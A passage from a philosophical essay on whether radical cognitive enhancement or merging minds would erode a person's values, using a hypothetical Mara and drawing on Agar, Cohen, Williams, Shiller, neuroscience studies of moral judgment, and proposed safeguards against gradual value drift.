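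But it also gives the ruthless capitalist a reason to avoid anyone who might make him kinder. If Mara's only defence of friendship is that she cares about it deeply, he can defend greed in the same way. You may have a reason to keep a value because it is yours, but others can reasonably ask whether it is worth keeping.

### What Mara would lose

Agar thinks that cognitive enhancement would threaten close relationships in particular. If Mara became vastly more intelligent and Tom didn't, the things they used to do together would bore her, and she might come to feel about him as an adult feels about a child. If they both became more intelligent, their interests might diverge.

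Davies finds the prediction about two enhanced people poorly supported. If they both love Bach, they may outgrow Bach and still share a love of music. He adds that clever people enjoy eating, travelling and talking with less clever people. Some couples still value their relationship when one of them has dementia, although Davies admits that most would avoid this if they could. He concludes that the risk enhancement poses to relationships is a reason for caution, but that large enough benefits could outweigh it.

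If Mara stopped caring about Tom, she might not mind, but she could still have lost something. Davies describes a young couple, deeply in love, who go into politics. They drift apart so slowly that they never notice a change, and end up in a marriage of convenience that reassures voters. Neither regrets it, and both regard their earlier love as naive. But if they could have foreseen this at the start, they would have had a strong reason to prevent it.

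People also lose interest in the things they loved as children, and few adults would have wanted to stay eight years old. Agar says growing up is a little tragic, but worth it because it leads to a long period in which our interests are fairly stable. He fears that people who could always enhance themselves again would never reach such a period. Davies compares their situation to walking along an endless beach that gets slightly better the further you go. If you never stop, you never swim, but most people would eventually pick a spot. Mara could likewise enhance herself for a while and then stop. Agar prefers a life that becomes stable in human adulthood, but Davies thinks what matters is having a stable period, whenever it comes.

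Life extension raises a different worry. Agar predicts that people who didn't age would be afraid to go out because they would have so much to lose. Suppose a trip to the cinema has a one in ten million chance of killing you. The trip shortens your expected life by about two minutes if you have 40 years left, and by nearly an hour if you have 1,000. Davies replies that people rarely think about risk like this, and that the longer they stayed at home, the more they would want to see their friends. Even if Agar is right, a frightened Mara would still value Tom and wish it were safer to visit him. Davies therefore thinks that Agar's worry about losing our values applies to cognitive enhancement but not to life extension.

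Blackford points out that many people welcome the new priorities that come with having a child or training as a doctor, so Mara's present values may include some openness to change. But a medical student can see what doctors are like, while the first people to enhance themselves radically will have no such examples.

### Keeping valuable things when better ones are available

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a kind of conservatism about value, on which we should be biased towards keeping valuable things that already exist, even if we could replace them with better ones. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* (Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, 2013) illustrates his view with Michelangelo's *David*. Suppose Michelangelo could carve an even better statue, *Eve*, but only by destroying *David* and reusing its unique material. Cohen would keep *David*, because someone who would make the exchange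 cares about the amount of beauty in the world but not about the particular thing that has it.

Cohen also thought that a thing can have personal value because of its relation to you. A bride may keep her wedding dress even if she could swap it for a prettier one. He applied both ideas to human nature. He would hesitate to use genetic engineering to eliminate envy, because our faults are part of what makes us the creatures we cherish. He accepted that a large enough gain could outweigh this bias, and thought that justice always outweighs it.

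Cohen's view explains how Mara could concede that merged minds have better values than hers and still think it would be a loss if hers disappeared. But the view also applies to the merged minds' values. If Michelangelo had destroyed *David* and carved *Eve*, it could then be wrong to destroy *Eve* to make a third, even better statue. Mara and the merged minds would each have a reason to keep their own values, and neither could use Cohen's view to show that the other should change.

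Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu test the view by changing the example. Suppose Michelangelo carves *Eve* from leftover material, leaves *David* alone, and immediately wants to break up *Eve* to make something better. This seems much less objectionable than destroying *David*. They infer that much of our reluctance to lose *David* comes from its long history with us, and not just from its existence and beauty.

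They also argue that enhancement can conserve what we value. Charles loves his wife Charlotte, but his pathological envy is ruining their marriage, and therapy hasn't helped. If he takes a drug that reduces envy, he loses a trait but may save the marriage. He is improving something he has rather than replacing it. Cohen himself wanted his Oxford college, All Souls, to keep its identity without staying exactly the same. Installing electricity there was presumably fine, but building a glass tower in the middle of the main quadrangle would not be, even if it were done gradually.

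Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu call changes that respect a thing's history "organic", and admit that it is hard to say exactly which changes qualify. For Mara, becoming a little more patient seems like installing electricity, and merging with a crowd of strangers seems like building the tower. But a merged mind might say that Mara had always wanted to be close to people, and that merging continued her history. Cohen's view doesn't settle which features of Mara matter most.

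Danaher, in *An Evaluative Conservative Case for Biomedical Enhancement*, uses Cohen's view to argue for enhancement. His argument goes like this:

1. We ought to keep our present set of values, even if a different set might be better.
2. Giving priority to biomedical enhancement can help us keep them when other technologies threaten them.
3. So we ought to give it priority.

The other technologies he has in mind are machines that take over people's jobs, governments' decisions and everyday tasks. Suppose a hospital replaces a surgeon with a robot that has steadier hands and never gets tired. The patients may do better, but the surgeon loses the work she has built her life around. The hospital could instead have paid for drugs to steady her hands and improve her concentration.

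Danaher considers the objection that a conservative should resist both the robots and the drugs. He agrees this might be ideal but doubts it is feasible, because businesses and governments already have strong incentives to automate. His argument works well for modest enhancements. But if the robots improve every year, the surgeon will need ever larger enhancements to keep up. At some point these will be radical, and if Agar is right, she may then stop caring about surgery. Danaher also accepts that the machines may outpace humans whatever conservatives do.

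### "Which side are you on?"

In his essay "The Human Prejudice", Bernard Williams imagines aliens who are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They study our history and conclude that our faults are incurable and that this part of the universe will not improve until they remove us. Some humans might be convinced and want to cooperate. Williams thinks the only question left to ask them is "Which side are you on?"

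Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011) raises the same question about malevolent aliens, but nobody needs loyalty as a reason to resist them. Williams's aliens are a harder case because they may be right. His reply is that humans are important to us. He doesn't claim that we are important to the universe, because he thinks there is no cosmic point of view from which anything could be important. A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The "Human Prejudice" ("privilege")*, gives the example of a human being trapped in a burning building. Hearing that someone is trapped is enough to make you want to send help, and you don't first ask how intelligent the person is.

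The obvious reply is that loyalty is not a justification, since white supremacists also ask people which side they are on. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016), which defends Williams, discusses Savulescu's complaint that Williams underestimates how similar favouring humans is to racism. Savulescu also objects that species membership is arbitrary and that Williams relies on a disputed view of reasons.

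Williams thinks the two cases differ because racists usually defend their preference with rationalisations about other people's intelligence or character, while people who rush to the burning building don't rely on any such claims. The difference is real, but it doesn't justify preferring our own kind. A racist who gave up all his false beliefs and still said "I just prefer my own kind" would be no less racist.

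Loyalty can be reasonable, but it isn't evidence that your side is right. A mother may refuse to testify against her son even though she knows he robbed a bank. Many people would respect her for this, but they would respect her less if she helped him rob another one. Similarly, Tom could refuse to help the aliens without believing that they were mistaken. But if they object that humans torture animals, his loyalty to humans doesn't entitle him to continue the torture.

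Williams's example also combines a threat to human values with a threat to human lives, because the aliens want to get rid of the values by getting rid of the humans. Tom can resist being killed whatever he thinks of human values. To isolate the question about values, suppose the aliens leave everyone alive and only persuade Tom's grandchildren to value different things. It is then much less clear who is on which side, since Tom's grandchildren are still his family. Mara's case is similar, because one of the merged minds used to be her.

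Williams also worried that enhancement endangers our "ethical identity as a species", and people who want to improve humanity may seem to dislike it. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu answer that leaving your husband for a better man is disloyal, but helping him overcome his envy is not. Similarly, parents send their children to school even though they love them as they are.

### The case for deferring

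If Tom defers to his doctor about his health, perhaps he should also defer to a wiser mind about how to live. Agar himself thinks we should defer to better reasoners about moral status. He can consistently deny that we should defer to them about what to enjoy, because he thinks what is good for them may not be good for us. But that reason doesn't apply to questions about what we owe one another. If a merged mind tells Tom he is treating his neighbours badly, he can't dismiss the criticism by saying that merged minds have different tastes.

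Tom's own values are also a product of change. Blackford observes that if our ancestors had foreseen the future, they might have prevented changes we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos. Bentham's Bulldog asks us to imagine the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society because they feared the future would otherwise be morally alien. We are glad they didn't, and our descendants may be just as glad if we don't force our values on them.

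This is a good reason not to make our values permanent. But any society would approve of the changes that produced it, so our approval is weak evidence that the next change will be an improvement. We have better evidence when a change answers a complaint that people already had, as abolition did, since enslaved people objected to slavery at the time. Tom can ask whether a new value answers anyone's complaint. If merged minds tell him to stop breaking promises to his sister, that probably answers one of hers.

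Derek Shiller goes much further in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argues that we have a strong moral reason to give future generations a far better world if we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice to ourselves. He thinks we may soon be able to create artificial creatures with whatever traits we choose, including traits that would give them better lives than ours. If we can, he concludes, we should engineer our own extinction so that they can have the planet's resources.

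Shiller's argument starts from something most people already value, that future lives should go well, so it doesn't require us to defer to anyone. It also doesn't obviously require killing, since people could stop having children. Cohen would say that Shiller treats humanity as Michelangelo would treat *David* if he destroyed it for a better statue. But as Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu point out, future humans don't exist yet, so Cohen's bias toward existing things may not protect them. It would more clearly protect existing things that depend on future humans, such as languages, cities and families. Shiller and a conservative like Cohen would disagree mainly about whether losing these is a "comparatively low cost."

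In the 2026 essay, Bentham's Bulldog argues that people should eventually hand most important decisions to AIs that reflect on ethics and revise their views, though he doesn't propose extinction. People should do this only with strong evidence that the AIs have no hidden aims, and only after the AIs have made good decisions about smaller things, such as running a company. He guesses that a future not guided by any particular moral values would be less than 10% as good as one that followed a reasonable compromise between moral theories, which in turn would be less than 10% as good as the best achievable future. If so, the unguided future would be less than 1% as good as the best one. Someone could think these guesses far too pessimistic and still believe that the stakes are high.

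### Would the result be alien?

One objection is that such AIs might discover moral truths humans don't care about and build a world humans would hate. Bentham's Bulldog gives several answers.

He points out that human values will change enormously over long periods anyway, unless somebody locks them in. If nobody guides this change, the values that last will be the ones that spread best, and these may be neither ours nor correct. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects human values to stay as they are, but some changes can still be worse than others even if change is inevitable. Parents who know that their daughter will come to disagree with them about many things can still object if a cult recruits her.

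Bentham's Bulldog also argues that if you would want something after reflecting more, you have a reason to want it now. His example is a drink you would refuse if you knew it was poisoned. But learning about the poison only helps you get what you already want, as it would help Williams's drinker to learn that his gin is petrol. It is less clear that Mara has a reason to value harmony over friendship just because some course of reflection would lead her to. Bentham's Bulldog would answer that he means only good reflection, which finds the moral truth if there is one, and that a moral truth is by definition something you should care about.

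We then need some way to tell which minds reflect well. Bentham's Bulldog compares letting humans veto the decisions of much wiser AIs to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. But we know Carlsen is better because he wins, and moral advice has no such test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs are better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers would partly judge by the values in dispute. Their judgment would still have some value, because they could notice if an AI found a flaw in their arguments that they had missed.

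His most practical answer is a deal in which humans keep control of the solar system, including the things they value there, and AIs decide how to use the distant resources of space, which most people hardly think about. Almost everything else would then go towards whatever is best. He admits that the deal might not satisfy everyone, because the best use of space might turn out to be a vast number of lives that are each barely worth living. Many people would be horrified by that even if it happened in another galaxy.

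The deal suits someone who wants to keep human values because they are ours, or because it would be a loss if they vanished, since neither reason requires those values to govern distant galaxies. Tom could accept a similar deal with the merged minds, in which he keeps his street and his friends and they live as they like across town. But he should not accept it if they plan to torture people there, because he objects to torture wherever it happens.

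## What happens to values when a mind is changed step by step?

Mara might hope to avoid the worst surprises by changing slowly. Instead of merging with strangers next week, she could take one small enhancement a month and check after each that she still cares about Tom and still thinks killing him is wrong. Nobody has enhanced a person this way, but doctors have studied people whose brains changed through injury or treatment, and psychologists have compared the moral opinions of people who differ in intelligence.

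### Moral judgment after brain damage

People need the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the front of the brain, for normal social emotions such as compassion, shame and guilt. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007) tested six people with damage to this region on both sides of the brain. Four had suffered a burst aneurysm and two had had tumour surgery. Most now had very little empathy, embarrassment or guilt, but their IQs ranged from 84 to 143 and they still knew the usual social and moral rules. Twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain and twelve healthy people took the same test.

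Everyone judged 50 imaginary situations. The groups gave similar answers to the 18 situations with no moral content and the 11 "impersonal" dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway boxcar from five people towards one. They differed over the 21 "personal" dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to stop the boxcar.

Eight of these personal dilemmas were easy. For example, all six patients agreed with the other groups that you shouldn't abandon your baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The other 13 were hard, such as whether to smother your baby to save a number of people. On these, the patients' odds of approving the harmful act were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the group with other brain damage. If healthy people approved 20% of the time, an odds ratio of 4.7 would mean patients approved about 54% of the time.

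This suggests that Mara's monthly check could miss a serious change. If an enhancement dulled her compassion, she might still say it would be wrong to abandon Tom for being inconvenient, but now be willing to kill him for the cure. Her check would need to include hard questions as well as easy ones.

The study by Koenigs and colleagues was small, and the difference between the patients and healthy people on the hard dilemmas was only just statistically significant. They also compared the patients with other people rather than with themselves before their injuries. But *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making* cites two other studies with the same result, and reports that such patients lack the usual bodily signs of emotion before they endorse harming someone.

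The rest of the evidence makes it hard to believe that these patients reason more clearly because emotion no longer distracts them. According to *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Damage*, they tend to judge actions by their outcomes and neglect intentions. Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010) found the same kind of problem in *Damage to ventromedial prefrontal cortex impairs judgment of harmful intent*. Someone who judged this way would be too lenient towards a man who tried to poison his friend but picked the wrong bottle. Khemiri, Guterstam and colleagues (2012), in *Alcohol Dependence Associated with Increased Utilitarian Moral Judgment*, found a shift towards sacrificing one person for many in 20 people dependent on alcohol, and alcohol dependence is unlikely to make moral reasoning clearer.

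The patients aren't consistently unemotional, either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Patients with ventromedial damage refuse unfair offers more often than other people, although refusing costs them money. Koenigs and colleagues attribute this to poorly controlled frustration. *The role of social cognition in decision making* concludes that a simple account of altered emotion can't explain both results, and adds that the game involved real money while the dilemmas were hypothetical.

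Damage to the hippocampus, which is important for memory, has the opposite effect. *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making* (McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2016) found that patients with this damage were less willing than other people to harm one person to save several. So if we treated every change in moral judgment after brain damage as an insight, we would have to accept contradictory insights.

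### Do more intelligent people have different values?

Mara may learn more from healthy people who are cleverer than she is. Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, ran two studies in which UK adults took tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning and answered a questionnaire about six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, reports that 463 people completed both parts of the first study and 857 completed the second. In both studies, people with higher reasoning scores endorsed all six concerns less strongly.

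The associations were modest, and the study can't show that intelligence weakens moral concern. People who distrust their moral intuitions might be drawn to work that sharpens reasoning. More intelligent people may also just be warier of choosing the strongest answer on a questionnaire.

Other studies have found different results. *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* (Hedrih, 2024) describes research on more than 15,000 Australian adults in which the more intelligent put more weight on benevolence and less on tradition and conformity. *Bright mind, moral mind?* (Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies in which intelligence was unrelated to whether people would sacrifice one person to save several. Across the studies, intelligent people fairly consistently care less about tradition, but the results conflict on Mara's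 main question, which is whether she would still care about Tom.

### The dispute over brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation is closer to what Mara has in mind, because it deliberately alters a living person's brain. Surgeons implant electrodes that deliver small electrical pulses, most often to relieve the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Pugh (2020), in *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, notes that some patients have become hypersexual and others apathetic. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a relative describes a man who had never cried at films and now cries as soon as one becomes emotional.

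Ethicists have written a great deal about such cases, and Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, argue that much of this writing went beyond the evidence. They reviewed more than 1,535 articles. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, report the review's finding that only 12.5% of first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link between stimulation and changes in personality or the self. None of the eight studies that investigated the question had a control group.

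Pugh and colleagues agree that such changes seem to be rare, but they think it matters less whether the current causes them directly. A man who can suddenly drive again may become impatient with the wife who used to drive him everywhere. His impatience would strain their marriage just as much whether it came from the electrode or from no longer needing her help. Gilbert and his colleagues, however, replying to their critics in *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), warn that exaggerated claims could frighten patients away from a treatment that would help them.

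The latest evidence on traits is fairly reassuring. *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) found very little evidence that deep brain stimulation changes traits such as agreeableness. But it found only one randomised trial, and most studies were too small to detect any effects except the strongest. Researchers had also done little work on goals, values and moral attitudes, which Wilt and colleagues treat as a separate layer of personality. So a patient could keep his usual temperament but come to value different things, and most of these studies would not have detected the change.

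We can't learn much about radical enhancement from this evidence. Brain damage removes capacities, whereas Mara wants to add them. Doctors use stimulation to try to return sick people to something like their earlier lives. Studies of intelligence compare different people, all within the human range, so they don't show what would happen to one person who became cleverer, let alone cleverer than anyone has ever been. The evidence does suggest that a change in someone's emotions can alter some of their moral judgments but not others. So it would be rash to assume that Mara's values would either all survive or all disappear.

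### A chain of neighbours

Mara can't predict her hundredth self, but perhaps she doesn't need to. Her second self could understand her first, her third could understand her second, and so on. If each self is satisfied with the next, it might seem that her hundredth would keep her current values.

A chain like this can help distant selves understand each other. People between Vienna and Amsterdam once spoke a series of dialects in which each village could understand the next, though a Viennese and an Amsterdammer could not understand each other. A message could still get from one city to the other if each village passed it on. In the same way, Mara's hundredth self could explain a decision to her ninety-ninth, who could put it in simpler terms for her ninety-eighth, and so on. But each retelling may lose something, and the original Mara can check the explanation only with the next self in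 the chain.

The chain is much less reliable at preserving agreement. Suppose that on Friday Mara would kill Tom only if this were the only way to save 1,000 strangers. Each enhancement lowers the number by a tenth, so her next self would do it for 900, and the one after that for 810. Each Mara thinks the one before her was slightly too strict and the one after her is slightly too lax, but considers both views clearly reasonable. After about fifty steps, she would kill him to save five, the number that a cure made from his brain would save. Friday's Mara would be horrified by this last Mara, even though no Mara in the chain was shocked by the next.

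Losses can accumulate even if each step keeps most of what mattered. Suppose there are 20 steps, and each independently keeps 95% of what mattered to Mara before it. At the end, about 36% (0.95^20) of what mattered to her on Friday remains. If each step keeps 99%, about 82% remains.

These percentages are invented, and it isn't clear what it would mean to keep 95% of your values. The losses also might not be independent. If every step threatened the same fragile 5%, Mara would lose that once and keep the rest. The calculation still helps show what a correction would do. Suppose Mara loses 5% at each step and then repairs half the damage. She could compare herself with her previous self and repair half of what the latest step lost, or compare herself with the original and repair half of everything missing since Friday.

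| What Mara does after each step | Left after 20 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 36% | 0.6% |
| Repairs half of what the latest step lost | 60% | 8% |
| Repairs half of everything missing since Friday | 95% | 95% |

Comparing each new self with the original, Mara as she was on Friday, limits the loss, because old damage keeps showing up until she repairs it. If each self is compared only with the one before it, any damage that survives one check becomes part of the standard for the next. But somebody would have to understand both her hundredth self and the original to compare them, and Mara wanted a chain of intermediate selves because nobody could. She would also have to translate her original values into her new concepts. Repairs based on this comparison would also undo her improvements as readily as her losses.

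### Value drift

People who write about amplifying human intelligence call the gradual loss of one's values "value drift". *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about enhancing people with brain implants, is fairly optimistic about it. People can observe and guide their own minds, and the essay's central claim is that their values become more stable as they get better at introspection. If Mara became more intelligent and also better at seeing how her own mind worked, she could notice her values drifting and stop the drift.

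The essay uses "value stability" in an unusual sense, though, to mean roughly a tendency to use one's power decisively to give humanity a long period of reflection, with as little interference as possible. A person could have stable values in this sense and still lose all her personal loyalties.

The essay describes ways that a mind could get stuck. In one example, an epileptic patient found that she got erotic pleasure from pressing a button that activated an electrode in her brain, and she pressed it until she was neglecting all her obligations. The essay predicts that most such traps would be disabling, which would limit the harm to others. If Mara pressed a button all day, she would be no danger to Tom. But losing empathy for outsiders wouldn't disable her, and after merging she might well count Tom as an outsider. The essay also acknowledges that it has no tools against traps that are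 harder to foresee.

Introspection seems a weak defence against the fifty small steps. If Mara looks inward at step 30, she finds a sincere belief that killing Tom is justified to save about 42 people, remembers once having a slightly higher figure, and sees nothing wrong with her mind. To notice the drift, she has to compare her belief with the one she held on Friday and find the difference worrying, and better self-knowledge doesn't guarantee that she will.

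Choosing the right people to enhance might help more. The essay suggests choosing people with long records of helping others, and enhancing several together in case one goes astray. One reader would look for people who have made sacrifices to keep promises without expecting a reward. This reader worries that kindness alone could turn into a concern for whatever beings would be best off, including new ones who could make better use of the resources that keep existing people alive. The author replies that a mind that grew out of kindness probably wouldn't kill people for that purpose. Mara, who turned down money to help Tom move house, would do well by the reader's criterion. But her record reflects the mind she had when she kept her promises, so it becomes weaker evidence about her current mind with each enhancement.

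Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, mainly argues that smarter humans would reduce the danger from artificial intelligence. He thinks good values depend partly on understanding, so more intelligence should help people find them. He also warns that if only a few people have access to intelligence amplification, they might deviate morally from everyone else. He prefers to make it widely available, so that the majority can keep deviants in check, as majorities do now.

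This remedy works if only a few people's values drift, but it fails if everyone's drift together. Suppose people in Mara's town can easily change what they want, and artificial minds faithfully carry out the majority's wishes, including its wishes about what to want next. A fashion for detachment leads people to reduce their affection for one another, which makes further detachment appealing. Even if a majority approved every change after honest reflection, the town could end up with values that nobody who lives there today would accept. Random changes probably wouldn't cancel out, either. Something that moves back and forth at random along a line keeps returning to its starting point, but values can change in so many directions that a town that drifts away from its original values is unlikely to return to them.

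Artificial minds that really served the town might foresee this drift and warn people. But to prevent it, they would have to give today's wishes some authority over tomorrow's. If that authority were complete, today's mistakes would become permanent.

### Going back

Mara's obvious precaution is to take small, reversible steps. Reversing a step requires a way to undo it and someone who wants to. Pugh and colleagues contrast drugs with brain stimulation on this point. Most drugs wear off, so a patient has to decide each day whether to continue, often when he feels the drug least. Stimulation is often continuous, so he has to actively decide to stop, and he makes that decision under its influence. Gilbert and colleagues cite a 2019 study of patients receiving stimulation with a title that begins "Woe betides anybody who tries to turn me down". Doctors may have to choose between what a patient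 wants with the current on and what he wanted in the long term without it.

Mara should therefore prefer enhancements that wear off unless she renews them. Every month she would spend a few days as something close to her Friday self, with memories of the month before, and decide whether to go on. But she can't remember a thought that her ordinary brain is unable to hold, so she might recall only that something had seemed wonderful. The precaution also doesn't help with changes that last, such as habits formed over months, or a merger with people who don't want to separate.

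Small steps also make each change harder to notice. If Mara had gone from 1,000 strangers to five in one night, she would have called a doctor. She should therefore compare herself with last month's Mara and, at long intervals, with Friday's Mara, and agree in advance on how large a difference should make her stop.

Mara could keep an unenhanced person as a reference, as medicine already does with people close to a patient. Koenigs and colleagues' ratings of their patients' empathy and guilt came partly from spouses and relatives, who had known the patients before and saw them every day. Tom could do this for Mara, and he would probably notice a loss of warmth before she did. He would be a poor judge of her new reasons, and he has an interest in whether she thinks it right to kill him, but that interest also gives him a motive to pay attention.

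The reader who favoured promise-keepers suggests leaving behind an earlier version of yourself with the power to undo changes. Earlier versions could also advise later ones, or all of them could vote. An earlier Mara would know better than Tom what she used to care about. But if the enhanced Mara is a separate copy, undoing the change might mean ending her life, as the reader notes, and she might ask to live. If she is a person, this safeguard protects Tom by threatening to kill her. A less drastic safeguard would let the earlier Mara limit the later one's power over other people without killing her.

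The arrangement also depends on the later Mara being honest with the earlier one, who may not be able to detect dishonesty. The reader expects the rules to decay into a "stupid broken formality" if nobody can ever amend them. Some version of Mara therefore has to be able to edit them, but then a much later version could remove her own supervision.

Requiring both selves to agree would deal with part of this. The earlier Mara would consent before each trial, and the later Mara would have to persuade her, on a day when the enhancement had worn off, that the change should stay. The later Mara's approval counts for little by itself, like the gratitude of someone who has been brainwashed. Most of the protection comes from the earlier Mara's veto, which can also block good changes. If each generation of slave owners had held a veto over what their children believed, some would have used it against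 abolition. Mara might reasonably keep the veto for changes that would make her more willing to harm people, and be less strict about changes to her taste in music.

### Drift or learning?

A veto like this would be easier to use well if Mara could tell drift from moral learning. In both cases she ends up with values she didn't have before. She has learned if she changed her mind because she noticed something relevant to the question, and drifted if something else moved her, such as fashion, convenience or a side effect of the enhancement. If someone comes to respect strangers because she has met some and found them much like her friends, she has learned something. Her ultimate values may not even have changed, since she may have valued people like her friends all along.

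A belief with a bad cause can still be true. A utilitarian could think that the patients with ventromedial damage give the right answer about the bridge. But even he should regard their agreement as luck, because whether an aneurysm bursts has nothing to do with whether there are good reasons to push people off bridges. Carlsmith's test for manipulation is also useful here. If Mara's figure for Tom fell by the same amount each month whatever she had been reading, she has probably drifted.

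The later Mara is in a poor position to apply this test. People are good at finding arguments for what they already believe, and a cleverer Mara will find better ones. At step 50 she can explain why 1,000 was a superstition, and she remembers that explanation as the reason she changed her mind. The earlier Mara can see that the figure has fallen, but she may not understand the argument for lowering it, in which case she would struggle to tell whether it is sound or just a clever excuse.

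They might do better if Mara committed herself in advance. Before their second study, Zakharin and Bates publicly recorded their predictions so they couldn't adjust them to fit the data. On Friday, Mara could likewise write down what would justify lowering the figure for Tom, such as learning that he had agreed to the risk, and what wouldn't, such as finding him boring. When a later Mara reports a lower figure, Tom can check her reasons against the list. But Friday's Mara can list only the reasons she can think of, and she wanted the enhancement partly to discover others. If the later Mara gives a reason that isn't on the list, Tom can insist that she leave him alone until she has explained it to someone who has nothing to gain from his brain.
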